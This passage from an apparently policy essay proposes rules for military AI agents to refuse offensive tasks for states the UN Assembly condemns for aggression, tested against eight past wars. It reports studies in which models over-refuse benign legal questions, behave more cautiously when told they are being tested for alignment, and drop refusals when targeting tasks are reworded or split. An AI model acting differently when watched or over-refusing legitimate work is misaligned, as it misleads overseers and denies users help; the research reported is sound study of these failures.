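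Courts are slower still. On 16 March 2022, 20 days after the invasion and two weeks after the Assembly's vote, the International Court of Justice ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine while the case was pending. Such interim orders would be useful mainly for wars on which the Assembly stays silent, and only if a treaty allows the Court to hear the case.

### When the agent should refuse

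All four rules are rough ways of balancing two mistakes. In false assistance, the agent helps an act of aggression. In false refusal, it declines to help a lawful use of force. Let *a* be the cost of false assistance, *b* the cost of false refusal, and *p* the probability that the state giving the orders is committing aggression. Count correct decisions as costing nothing. Helping then has an expected cost of *pa*, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*b*. The agent should refuse when

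*pa* > (1 − *p*)*b*, which is the same as *p* > *b* / (*a* + *b*).

The harm from wrongly refusing or wrongly helping depends on the task. If an agent wrongly refuses to plan a missile strike, officers can usually plan it themselves more slowly, while wrongly helping may kill people who had done nothing to provoke an attack. Wrongly refusing to shoot down a missile heading for a city lets the missile land. Estimates of both harms should include only the difference the AI makes. Suppose that on the first day of the 2022 invasion an agent put *p* at 0.95 for Russia and 0.03 for Ukraine.

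| Task | *a* | *b* | Refuse when *p* is above | Agent working for Russia | Agent working for Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a strike on the other country | 8 | 2 | 0.20 | Refuses | Helps |
| Intercepting a missile aimed at a city | 1 | 49 | 0.98 | Helps | Helps |

For the strike, helping Russia has an expected loss of 7.6, compared with 0.1 for refusing. For Ukraine, helping has an expected loss of 0.24, compared with 1.94 for refusing. Both calculations use the same loss values, but the probabilities differ so much that the decisions are opposite. Help with air defence continues for both sides, even a probable aggressor, because a mistake would harm its own civilians.

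Now take a clash at sea in which each navy says the other fired first. Let *q* be the probability that the agent's own side did. Suppose that the chance of aggression is 0.8 if it did and 0.1 if it did not, since firing first can be lawful and a state that was fired on may respond far too heavily. Then

*p* = 0.8*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*) = 0.1 + 0.7*q*.

If an agent has no idea who fired first, *q* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.45. Agents on both sides would then refuse to plan strikes but keep running their air defences. That might calm the crisis if both navies relied on such agents. If only one navy did, it would lose help with its strikes while its opponent lost nothing, even though it could be the victim.

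The result is also very sensitive to evidence about who fired first. The agent helps with a strike only if *q* is below about 0.14. A government could show it a radar recording that seems to prove the other side fired first. If the agent took the recording at face value and lowered *q* to 0.1, it would help. But the agent should consider how likely its government would be to produce such a recording in each case. If the government would show one 90% of the time when the other side fired first and 60% of the time when its own side did, the recording is weak evidence, and *q* falls only from 0.5 to 0.4. That makes *p* 0.38, so the agent still refuses.

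Outside evidence can be much stronger. If an Assembly determination multiplies the odds of aggression by 20, as in the earlier illustration, it would raise *p* from 0.45 to about 0.94. A vetoed Security Council draft would have a smaller effect, but it could still change *p* more than anything the government supplies.

A government can manipulate the harm estimates as easily as the evidence. If it persuaded the designers to rate the harm of refusing to plan a strike at 32 instead of 2, the threshold would rise from 0.20 to 0.80, and the agent would help in the disputed clash. The estimates should be public, tied to kinds of task, and fixed before a war, because every government at war will say that its survival is at stake.

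A more basic objection to the formula is that war resists this sort of calculation, as Renic (2026) argues in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*. His example is American officials in Vietnam, who relied on irrelevant and often inaccurate statistics and paid too little attention to Vietnamese history and culture. He fears that AI will make decisions about war look like engineering problems and discourage people from thinking about what those decisions are meant to achieve. His doubt applies here too, although he is writing about predictions of victory and escalation, and aggression is a judgment about something a state has already done. Nobody can measure that a war is 45% likely to be aggression, and such a figure suggests a precision that the agent does not have.

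The formula is still useful for designing the rule in advance. For example, it shows that missile strikes and air defence need different thresholds, and that uncertainty about the first shot should stop some tasks long before others. A working system could use a few broad levels of confidence instead of decimals and send cases near a boundary to a person outside the chain of command, if the government allowed one.

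### Shortening the wait

Three changes could bring the Assembly's finding forward, though each would save a different part of the delay.

The first is a standing emergency session, like those still open on Ukraine and the occupied Palestinian territory, but covering any use of force between states. States would then not have to gather the votes to call a session for each new war. A standing session might not fit the Uniting for Peace resolution, which applies when the Security Council has failed to act in a particular case.

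A session that never closed would probably also save less time than it seems. The Assembly was in regular session when the United States invaded Grenada and in winter recess when it invaded Panama, yet each resolution came six days after the veto. Regular sessions need no convening, but on average they have been much slower than emergency ones. Part of that gap must be a selection effect, since states call emergency sessions for the wars they consider urgent. Gaston and colleagues think the emergency procedure itself also adds political impetus, which a permanent session might lose.

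Fixed deadlines have a mixed record. The veto initiative requires a debate within ten working days, and in the five most recent debates Gaston lists, the Assembly met 8 to 13 days after the veto. In 2022, when enough governments wanted to act, it took only five days to condemn Russia. A deadline helps only if the debate has to end in a vote, and it helps most with wars that governments would rather not address.

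The second option is to agree on a draft in advance. In peacetime, the Assembly could adopt a model text stating that one state had used force against another in violation of Article 2(4), with blanks for the two states, the date and the place. When a war began, members would vote on how to fill in the blanks. States already reuse old wording, as they did for Grenada and Panama. A model text might save only a day or two, since sponsors have usually had a draft ready. Fixed wording would mainly help the AI system, by leaving little doubt about whether a resolution contained a finding.

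Diplomacy would suffer. Sponsors often soften a text to win votes, and some would have to choose between a resolution strong enough to affect the model and a milder one that more states could support. An accused government would press for the milder one.

The third change, provisional findings, would let the Assembly act quickly without committing itself for years. It could find within three days that a state appeared to have committed aggression, and the finding would lapse after thirty days unless a second vote confirmed it. That would give the accused state time to present evidence and limit the harm from a mistaken early finding. But the finding's supporters would have to win two hard votes instead of one, and the accused state would have thirty days to lobby the governments that had supported the first.

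A designer could get much of the same effect without any change at the UN. The agent could treat a vetoed Council draft as a provisional finding if the draft named a state, called its use of force unlawful and won at least nine votes. It would refuse offensive tasks for that state for thirty days, then resume them unless the Assembly had confirmed the finding. Thirty days would have been enough for all eight wars in the table, in which the Assembly adopted its text within twelve days of the veto, but not for Libya in 1986, where confirmation took seven months.

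Under this rule, a permanent member's own veto would trigger the restraint on its agents. The government could avoid that only by keeping the draft from reaching a vote or winning nine votes, and it would start pressuring the Council's elected members in the first hours of the war.

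## Complete rules tested on past wars

A deployed AI agent needs one complete rule that specifies which words in a resolution count, how many votes they need, and what to do when the Assembly has not voted. The strict, broad and mixed rules below cover most of the plausible range. They often give different results when applied to eight wars between 1951 and 2026.

### A strict, a broad and a mixed rule

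All three rules rely on an authenticated record of Assembly findings. They apply to any agent whose task would help the condemned state, including an ally's agent.

The strict rule requires the word "aggression" and a very large majority.

1. Look up the state that the task would help.
2. Check whether the Assembly has stated in an operative paragraph that this state committed aggression.
3. Check whether two thirds of all UN members voted for that resolution. Today that means 129 of 193.
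4. If both conditions hold, refuse offensive tasks in the war that the resolution describes. Otherwise, help.

The broad rule accepts any Assembly determination and uses the Assembly's own voting rule.

1. Look up the state that the task would help.
2. Check whether the Assembly has named this state and said that it committed aggression or otherwise used force unlawfully.
3. Check that at least twice as many states voted yes as no.
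4. If both conditions hold, refuse offensive tasks in that war. Otherwise, help.

The mixed rule treats an Assembly finding as strong evidence, alongside court rulings and the agent's own reading of the facts.

1. Compare the operation with the acts listed in Article 3 of the 1974 definition. If none fits and no outside body has condemned the operation, help.
2. Otherwise, estimate the chance that the operation is aggression. Use public facts and the government's own case, but give little weight to evidence that the government would have produced in any event.
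3. Multiply the odds by 20 if an Assembly determination names the state, by 5 if the Assembly has deplored the intervention without naming anyone, and by 50 if an international court has ruled the force unlawful. Divide the odds by 50 if a court has ruled it lawful. If outside bodies have said nothing, leave the odds unchanged.
4. Refuse a task if the resulting chance is above the published threshold for that kind of task, such as 20% for planning a strike.

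These factors are invented for illustration. Multiplying them also treats the findings as independent, so a designer should use a smaller factor for a court that relied on the Assembly's resolutions.

Let *q* be the agent's own estimate in step 2 and *F* the combined factor from step 3. With a 20% threshold, the agent refuses to plan a strike when

*F* × *q* / (1 − *q*) > 0.25, which is the same as *q* > 1 / (1 + 4*F*).

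With no outside finding, *F* is 1 and the agent relies on its own judgment, refusing if its estimate is above 20%. After an Assembly determination, the threshold falls to about 1.2%, so the vote determines the outcome in almost every case.

### The eight wars

The table shows when the strict and broad rules trigger. For the mixed rule, it gives the estimate above which the agent refuses to plan strikes once the Assembly has acted. If the Assembly never acted, it gives 20%. The majority required by the strict rule scales with the UN's membership, so 40 votes were enough in 1951, when the UN had 60 members.

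| War | Strict rule | Broad rule | Mixed rule: refuses above |
|---|---|---|---|
| China in Korea, 1951 | 1 February 1951 | 1 February 1951 | 1.2% |
| Afghanistan, 1979–80 | Never; no state named | Never; no state named | 5% |
| Golan Heights, 1982 | Never; too few votes | 5 February 1982 | 1.2% |
| Grenada, 1983 | Never; no state named | Never; no state named | 5% |
| Panama, 1989 | Never; no "aggression", too few votes | 29 December 1989 | 1.2% |
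| Iraq, 2003 | Never; no vote | Never; no vote | 20% |
| Ukraine, 2022 | 2 March 2022 | 2 March 2022 | 1.2% |
| Venezuela, 2026 | Never; no vote | Never; no vote | 20% |

Among the cases tested, the strict rule triggers only against China and Russia. The Afghanistan and Grenada resolutions fail only because of their wording, since more than two thirds of members voted for each (104 of 152 and 108 of 158). The Golan resolution has the required wording, but fewer than two thirds of members voted for it. The strict rule would also have triggered on Israel's 1981 air strike on the Osirak reactor, which 109 of 157 members voted to call an act of aggression.

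The broad rule triggers four times, against China, Israel, the United States and Russia, so it looks less one-sided. But the two extra triggers, against Israel and the United States, would have stopped little. Israel was not fighting for the Golan Heights in February 1982. When the Assembly voted on Panama, US forces already controlled the country and Noriega had taken refuge in the Vatican's embassy. The two rules differ more in which governments trigger them than in how many attacks they would have stopped.

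A designer could widen the broad rule by letting a review panel name the invader when a resolution does not. The resolution on Grenada would then trigger the rule eight days after the invasion. The one on Afghanistan might trigger it after twenty days, if the panel took "inconsistent" with sovereignty to mean unlawful. It was clear who had invaded both countries, but in a war with unmarked troops the panel would have much more power, because it would have to decide who the invader was.

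The mixed rule's factor for courts never applies in the eight wars, because no international court appears to have ruled on whether the force itself was lawful in any of them.

### Results that depend on who was right

A rule is right to trigger only if the war was unlawful, so which rule does better depends on which of the eight wars were unlawful. Governments defended all eight. If all were unlawful, the strict rule missed six and the broad rule missed four. If only Russia's invasion of Ukraine was unlawful, the strict rule made one false refusal, against China, and the broad rule made three.

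China called its soldiers in Korea volunteers and said the UN forces advancing towards its border were a threat. Beijing had no vote in the Assembly that condemned it. Both rules would have denied China help for the remaining two and a half years of the war, even if its justification was sound.

The broad rule treats the US invasions of Grenada and Panama differently, although the justifications for them were similar. In Grenada, the United States relied on requests from the governor-general and neighbouring Caribbean states, and on danger to American students. In Panama, it cited attacks on its personnel, its right to defend the canal, and the consent of Guillermo Endara, who had apparently won the election that Noriega annulled. Few lawyers would accept one case and reject the other. The rule separates them because the Assembly named the United States in only one of the two resolutions,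 so it is probably wrong about one of them, regardless of whether the invasions were justified.

The Soviet Union said that Afghanistan's government had invited its troops, but those troops killed the president, Hafizullah Amin, within days of arriving. An agent using the mixed rule could consider the killing, while one using the strict or broad rule would consider only the wording and the vote.

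In 2003 the United States and Britain argued that Iraq had breached the disarmament terms of the 1991 ceasefire, and that this revived the Security Council's earlier permission to use force. An agent that found the arguments evenly balanced would start with a 50% probability of aggression and refuse to help plan the invasion. If a designer raised the threshold for refusal to 80%, the same agent would help. At that threshold, an Assembly finding of aggression would still lead an agent to refuse unless its initial estimate was below about 17%. The argument about a breach also depended on whether Iraq had banned weapons, and most of the evidence for them came from the governments that wanted to invade.

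For Venezuela, the outcome depends on whether step 1 of the mixed rule catches a raid that the planner calls an arrest. If it does, the agent would probably put the chance of aggression above 20% and refuse. Otherwise, the agent never estimates that chance. The mixed rule is the only one of the three that could have stopped any of the planning for that raid, but it is also the only one that a planner could defeat with a well-worded request.

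### What a trigger stops

A trigger should stop the agent's help with attacks and leave its other work alone.

| Task for the condemned state | Under the restraint |
|---|---|
| Planning attacks, choosing targets, guiding weapons | Stops |
| Intelligence, cyber operations and supplies for those attacks | Stops |
| Medical care, evacuation, mine clearance, care of prisoners | Continues |
| Shooting down missiles aimed at towns | Continues |
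| Planning a withdrawal and protecting troops as they leave | Continues |
| Work unrelated to the war | Continues |

Supplies are the hardest category, because the same fuel moves tanks and ambulances. The software around the agent could tie each task to a named operation, so that the agent refuses fuel for an assault without refusing it to the whole army. Withdrawal is also difficult, because troops may need covering fire as they leave, and a commander could describe a new offensive as protection for a retreat. The agent can check whether the troops are moving towards their own border.

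The invaded state's agents keep helping it, including with strikes and advances on the aggressor's territory. That state must still use only necessary and proportionate force and obey the laws of war. If Ukraine tried to annex a Russian region, the strict and broad rules would let its agents help until the Assembly made a separate finding.

The condemned state also needs a rule for defending itself against these counter-attacks. In law, an aggressor gains no right of self-defence against a lawful response, so Russia's operation to drive Ukrainian troops out of the Kursk region was arguably part of its aggression. But few governments would buy software that did nothing while a foreign army crossed their border. As a workable compromise, the agent could help defend recognised national territory but not strike across the border. In occupied Crimea, it could intercept a missile heading for a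 town but not one heading for an army depot. When it cannot tell which, it should intercept, because letting the missile through may kill civilians, which is worse than Ukraine losing a missile.

### Declining without sabotage

When the restraint applies, the agent tells the user that it is refusing, cites the resolution and paragraph, and returns the task with every file intact. It does nothing beyond this, so it does not hand over a deliberately bad plan, delete data, warn the other side or pretend to work. If a finding arrives mid-task, the agent completes any step that would be dangerous to abandon, such as landing an aircraft, and passes the rest to a person. It does not resist if its operators decide to shut it down, retrain it or replace it.

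Officers can easily get around an agent that only refuses openly, by planning a strike themselves or switching to another system. But an agent that sabotaged a war or resisted shutdown would be acting on its own authority, based on a vote that might be mistaken, and no commander could safely trust it with air defence. Inspectors can also check a log of open refusals much more easily than they can detect subtle sabotage.

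Even an open refusal faces a philosophical objection. Holland Michel argues in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons* that preventing a person from breaking the law is not the same as enabling that person to obey it. When a machine blocks an unlawful order, the person has neither obeyed nor broken the law, and the result is "some third thing". He fears that weapons with such safeguards would weaken the human agency that lawful use of force requires.

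An agent following one of the three rules would only be applying a setting, not making a moral choice as the German major Florian Pfaff did in 2003. Pfaff refused to continue work on a military software project because he thought it might support the war in Iraq. A military court demoted him, but in 2005 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that his freedom of conscience protected him. It also expressed serious doubts about the war's legality.

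The objection describes refusal correctly, but it is a weak reason to do without the restraint. The restraint is meant to withhold help from an unlawful attack, whatever the user intended. The agent leaves the user other ways to carry out the order, so the choice remains the user's. An officer who reads why the agent refused and then plans the strike by hand has decided to go ahead. Holland Michel's worry applies more to tasks the agent accepts, where automation bias could stop officers from asking whether the war is lawful.

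### When the restraint ends

The restraint should end when the unlawful conduct ends, even if support for the finding fades sooner. Suppose the finding against Russia lapsed unless the Assembly renewed it every two years with the strict rule's majority of 129 votes. The resolution of February 2023 would have renewed it with 141 votes, but no later resolution on the war came near 129. The restraint would have ended in February 2025, while Russian troops still occupied about a fifth of Ukraine.

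The restraint should end as soon as the Assembly revokes its condemnation. Otherwise, it should end when the condemned state has withdrawn or the two states have made peace. A peace agreement needs some scrutiny because an invader can dictate the terms. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state obtained it through the unlawful threat or use of force. The body that keeps the record could therefore wait for the Assembly to endorse the agreement.

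A ceasefire should only suspend the restraint, so that it returns without a new vote if the condemned state attacks again. If each side blames the other for renewed fighting, the restraint could return while a review panel examines the evidence, because the Assembly has already found against the condemned state. In Korea, the armistice of July 1953 would have suspended the restraint on China, and the departure of the last Chinese troops in 1958 would have ended it.

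The Golan Heights are a harder case because Israel still holds them. Under the broad rule, a restraint that began in 1982 would still be in force in 2026, although it would cover only attacks connected with keeping that territory. Israel could fairly object to a restraint that long. A review every ten years would let the Assembly end it, but it would stay in place if nobody called a vote.

### Whether models refuse on legal grounds

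All three rules work only if the model refuses reliably. In *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) tested eight models on 322 prompts that each openly violated a customary rule of the law of armed conflict. One prompt asked how to disguise fighters as civilians. Three other language models voted on whether each answer was a refusal. Refusal rates ranged from 88.82% for Mistral Large to 100% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

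The perfect score came partly from excessive caution, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet also failed to answer about a third of the benign prompts. Mavi and colleagues then added a standing instruction that listed what the law forbids and requires. With it, Claude answered 94% of benign prompts, up from 66%, and refused 98% of unlawful prompts with an explanation, up from 25%. This is encouraging for a restraint, since a short written rule reduced false refusals and produced reasons that an officer could check. Technical requests were more of a problem. When one prompt combined an attack on hospitals with a programming task, some models objected but still returned part of the code.

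Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for the opposite mistake in *ARMOR 2025*. They gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, the rules of engagement and US military ethics, and counted every refusal as an error. Average accuracy ranged from 81% to 95%. Refusals were rare but clustered in serious matters, such as when troops may open fire and how they must treat detainees. Words like "engage" seemed to set off some models' safety filters. One Qwen model refused questions about neutrality, the law for states that stay out of a war, which suggests that questions about relations between states may also cause false refusals.

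Answering questions correctly is easier than behaving lawfully in a long task. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran three models through 90 simulated crises, and all three chose some civilian targets. Their tolerance for civilian harm, on his scale, rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. A restraint would have to keep working despite that kind of change. *WARBENCH* found that the leading closed models mostly complied with the law, but small models suited to field equipment had violation rates near 70%. An army might therefore test the restraint on a large model at headquarters and use a much less reliable one at the front.

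The newest test, Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (17 November 2026), asked frontier models to find people and targets in drone and satellite images. The models seldom refused, and describing the task differently usually overcame their refusals. Many models marked a school in Minab, Iran, that a US strike had hit in February, killing more than 150 civilians. Models typically refuse to make the decision to strike, so Vals AI asked only for the targeting information that such a decision depends on. A planner could divide an invasion into small tasks in the same way. The software therefore has to track the whole operation, because a model cannot determine from a single image which war the image belongs to.

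None of these tests measured whether a model would refuse to help with a carefully conducted attack because the war itself was unlawful. A model could refuse all 322 of Mavi and colleagues' unlawful prompts and still plan an unlawful invasion that spared hospitals.

*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) came closer by asking 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios varied the chance of success, domestic support, the economic cost and the numbers of civilian and military victims, but not the legal grounds. The stated aim was always to force another government to change its policy, which is not self-defence, so a model that applied the Charter should have answered zero every time. The average answer was 20.72. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 of the 20 models.

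When Chupilkin added one sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values, average willingness to start the war fell by 13.43 points, and all 20 models became less willing. An inspector who told a model that its restraint was being tested could therefore see much more restraint than the army would later. Hernandez Delgado proposes a legal compliance benchmark that checks for this kind of change between settings, and monitoring after deployment.

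The mixed rule is also weak because it depends on the model's own judgment, which may favour the country it works for, and a military agent always knows which country that is. When Abboud and colleagues told models the user's nationality, the average shift towards the user's country was small, but two Qwen models shifted significantly towards the aggressor when the user came from that country.

A direct test would give the model the same request, such as planning a strike on a military airfield, from a state that the Assembly had condemned, from that state's victim, and from a state with no finding against it. Other versions would call the operation an arrest or divide it into small steps. The false refusal rate would be the share of the victim's requests that the model refused, and the false assistance rate would be the share of the condemned state's requests that it accepted.

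### Adoption by one state or by treaty

A government could adopt one of these rules for its own forces without waiting for others. Some governments have a legal reason to do so. Germany's constitution, for example, prohibits preparations for a war of aggression, and one of these rules would extend that ban to the software used in such preparations.

Opponents would say that a restrained state fights at a disadvantage. Under the strict and broad rules, a state loses AI help only after the Assembly condemns it, so a government that does not attack others is harmed only if the Assembly is wrong, though that harm could be serious. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) warns that an autonomous weapon that wrongly refused a lawful target could endanger the allies relying on it. The mixed rule carries more of this risk, because the agent's own mistake could leave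 a state without help on the first day of its defence. A state acting alone would do better to choose the strict or broad rule and keep enough officers who can plan without AI.

In a reciprocal treaty, states would accept the same restraint and check each other's systems. *Treaty-Following AI* calls such a commitment self-executing, because the AI agents carry it out themselves. But inspections could expose military secrets, and the great powers would probably refuse to sign. The United States and Russia have both used force in ways the Assembly condemned, and neither has much reason to give such a vote power over its weapons.

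Other states could begin without them, as they did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, yet it greatly reduced the use and trade of mines. But a restraint on aggression depends more on who joins, because it does little if the likely aggressors stay out, while a mine ban does some good wherever it applies. Members may also leave when danger rises, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the mine ban because of the threat from Russia.

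Two rivals could make a narrower agreement covering only wars between them. It would suit neighbours that fear a surprise attack, provided the Assembly was willing to assign blame. In 1971, such an agreement between India and Pakistan would have restrained nobody under either the strict or the broad rule, because the Assembly blamed neither country.

### Adoption by a developer or as an export condition

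A developer could set limits faster than any treaty could, and those limits could apply directly to a great power's armed forces. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon suggests that they might meet resistance. The company insisted on only two limits, neither about which wars to fight, and Open Magazine's *The Claude War* reports that a $200 million contract collapsed. A limit that depended on a UN vote would probably meet more resistance.

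Much of that resistance would be about democracy. In a piece on the Ukrainian site iPress, Will Thibeau, who directs the American Military Project at the Claremont Institute, argues much as Thayer did that technology companies should not replace the decisions of elected authorities with their own ethical rules. Using the Assembly's votes instead of a company's rules would only partly answer this objection, since foreign governments cast nearly all of those votes.

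Lawfare's proceedings partly answer this objection. They argue that law is a better guide for AI agents than private ethics because it is more legitimate and more precise, comes from recognised sources, and has ways to settle disputes. An Assembly finding does well on source and precision, since anyone can read the paragraph and check the vote, but badly on legitimacy within a particular country and on settling disputes. The objection is therefore strongest when a developer imposes the rule alone, and much weaker if a legislature adopts it. Dropping the restraint should then require a new law, so that a government cannot do it privately just before an invasion.

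An exporting state could instead require the restraint in AI systems that it sells to foreign armed forces. Arms sales already carry similar conditions. US law limits the use of American weapons mainly to legitimate self-defence and internal security, and the Reagan administration delayed delivery of fighter aircraft to Israel after the Osirak raid. The United States judged Israel's conduct itself in that case. If an Assembly vote triggered the restraint, a customer could not avoid it by staying on good terms with the seller, which is one reason sellers might not want such a trigger.

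Export conditions would bind countries that buy AI but not those that build it. Buyers could also switch to a less demanding supplier, or run an openly published model and remove the restraint.

*Treaty-Following AI* suggests that middle powers could make access to their markets conditional on standards for AI agents. Such a condition has little effect on a foreign army's internal systems, but a state that hosts foreign bases has more leverage. To avoid becoming an aggressor itself under Article 3(f), it could require that any AI system used to plan operations from those bases include the restraint, and close the bases to forces that refused.
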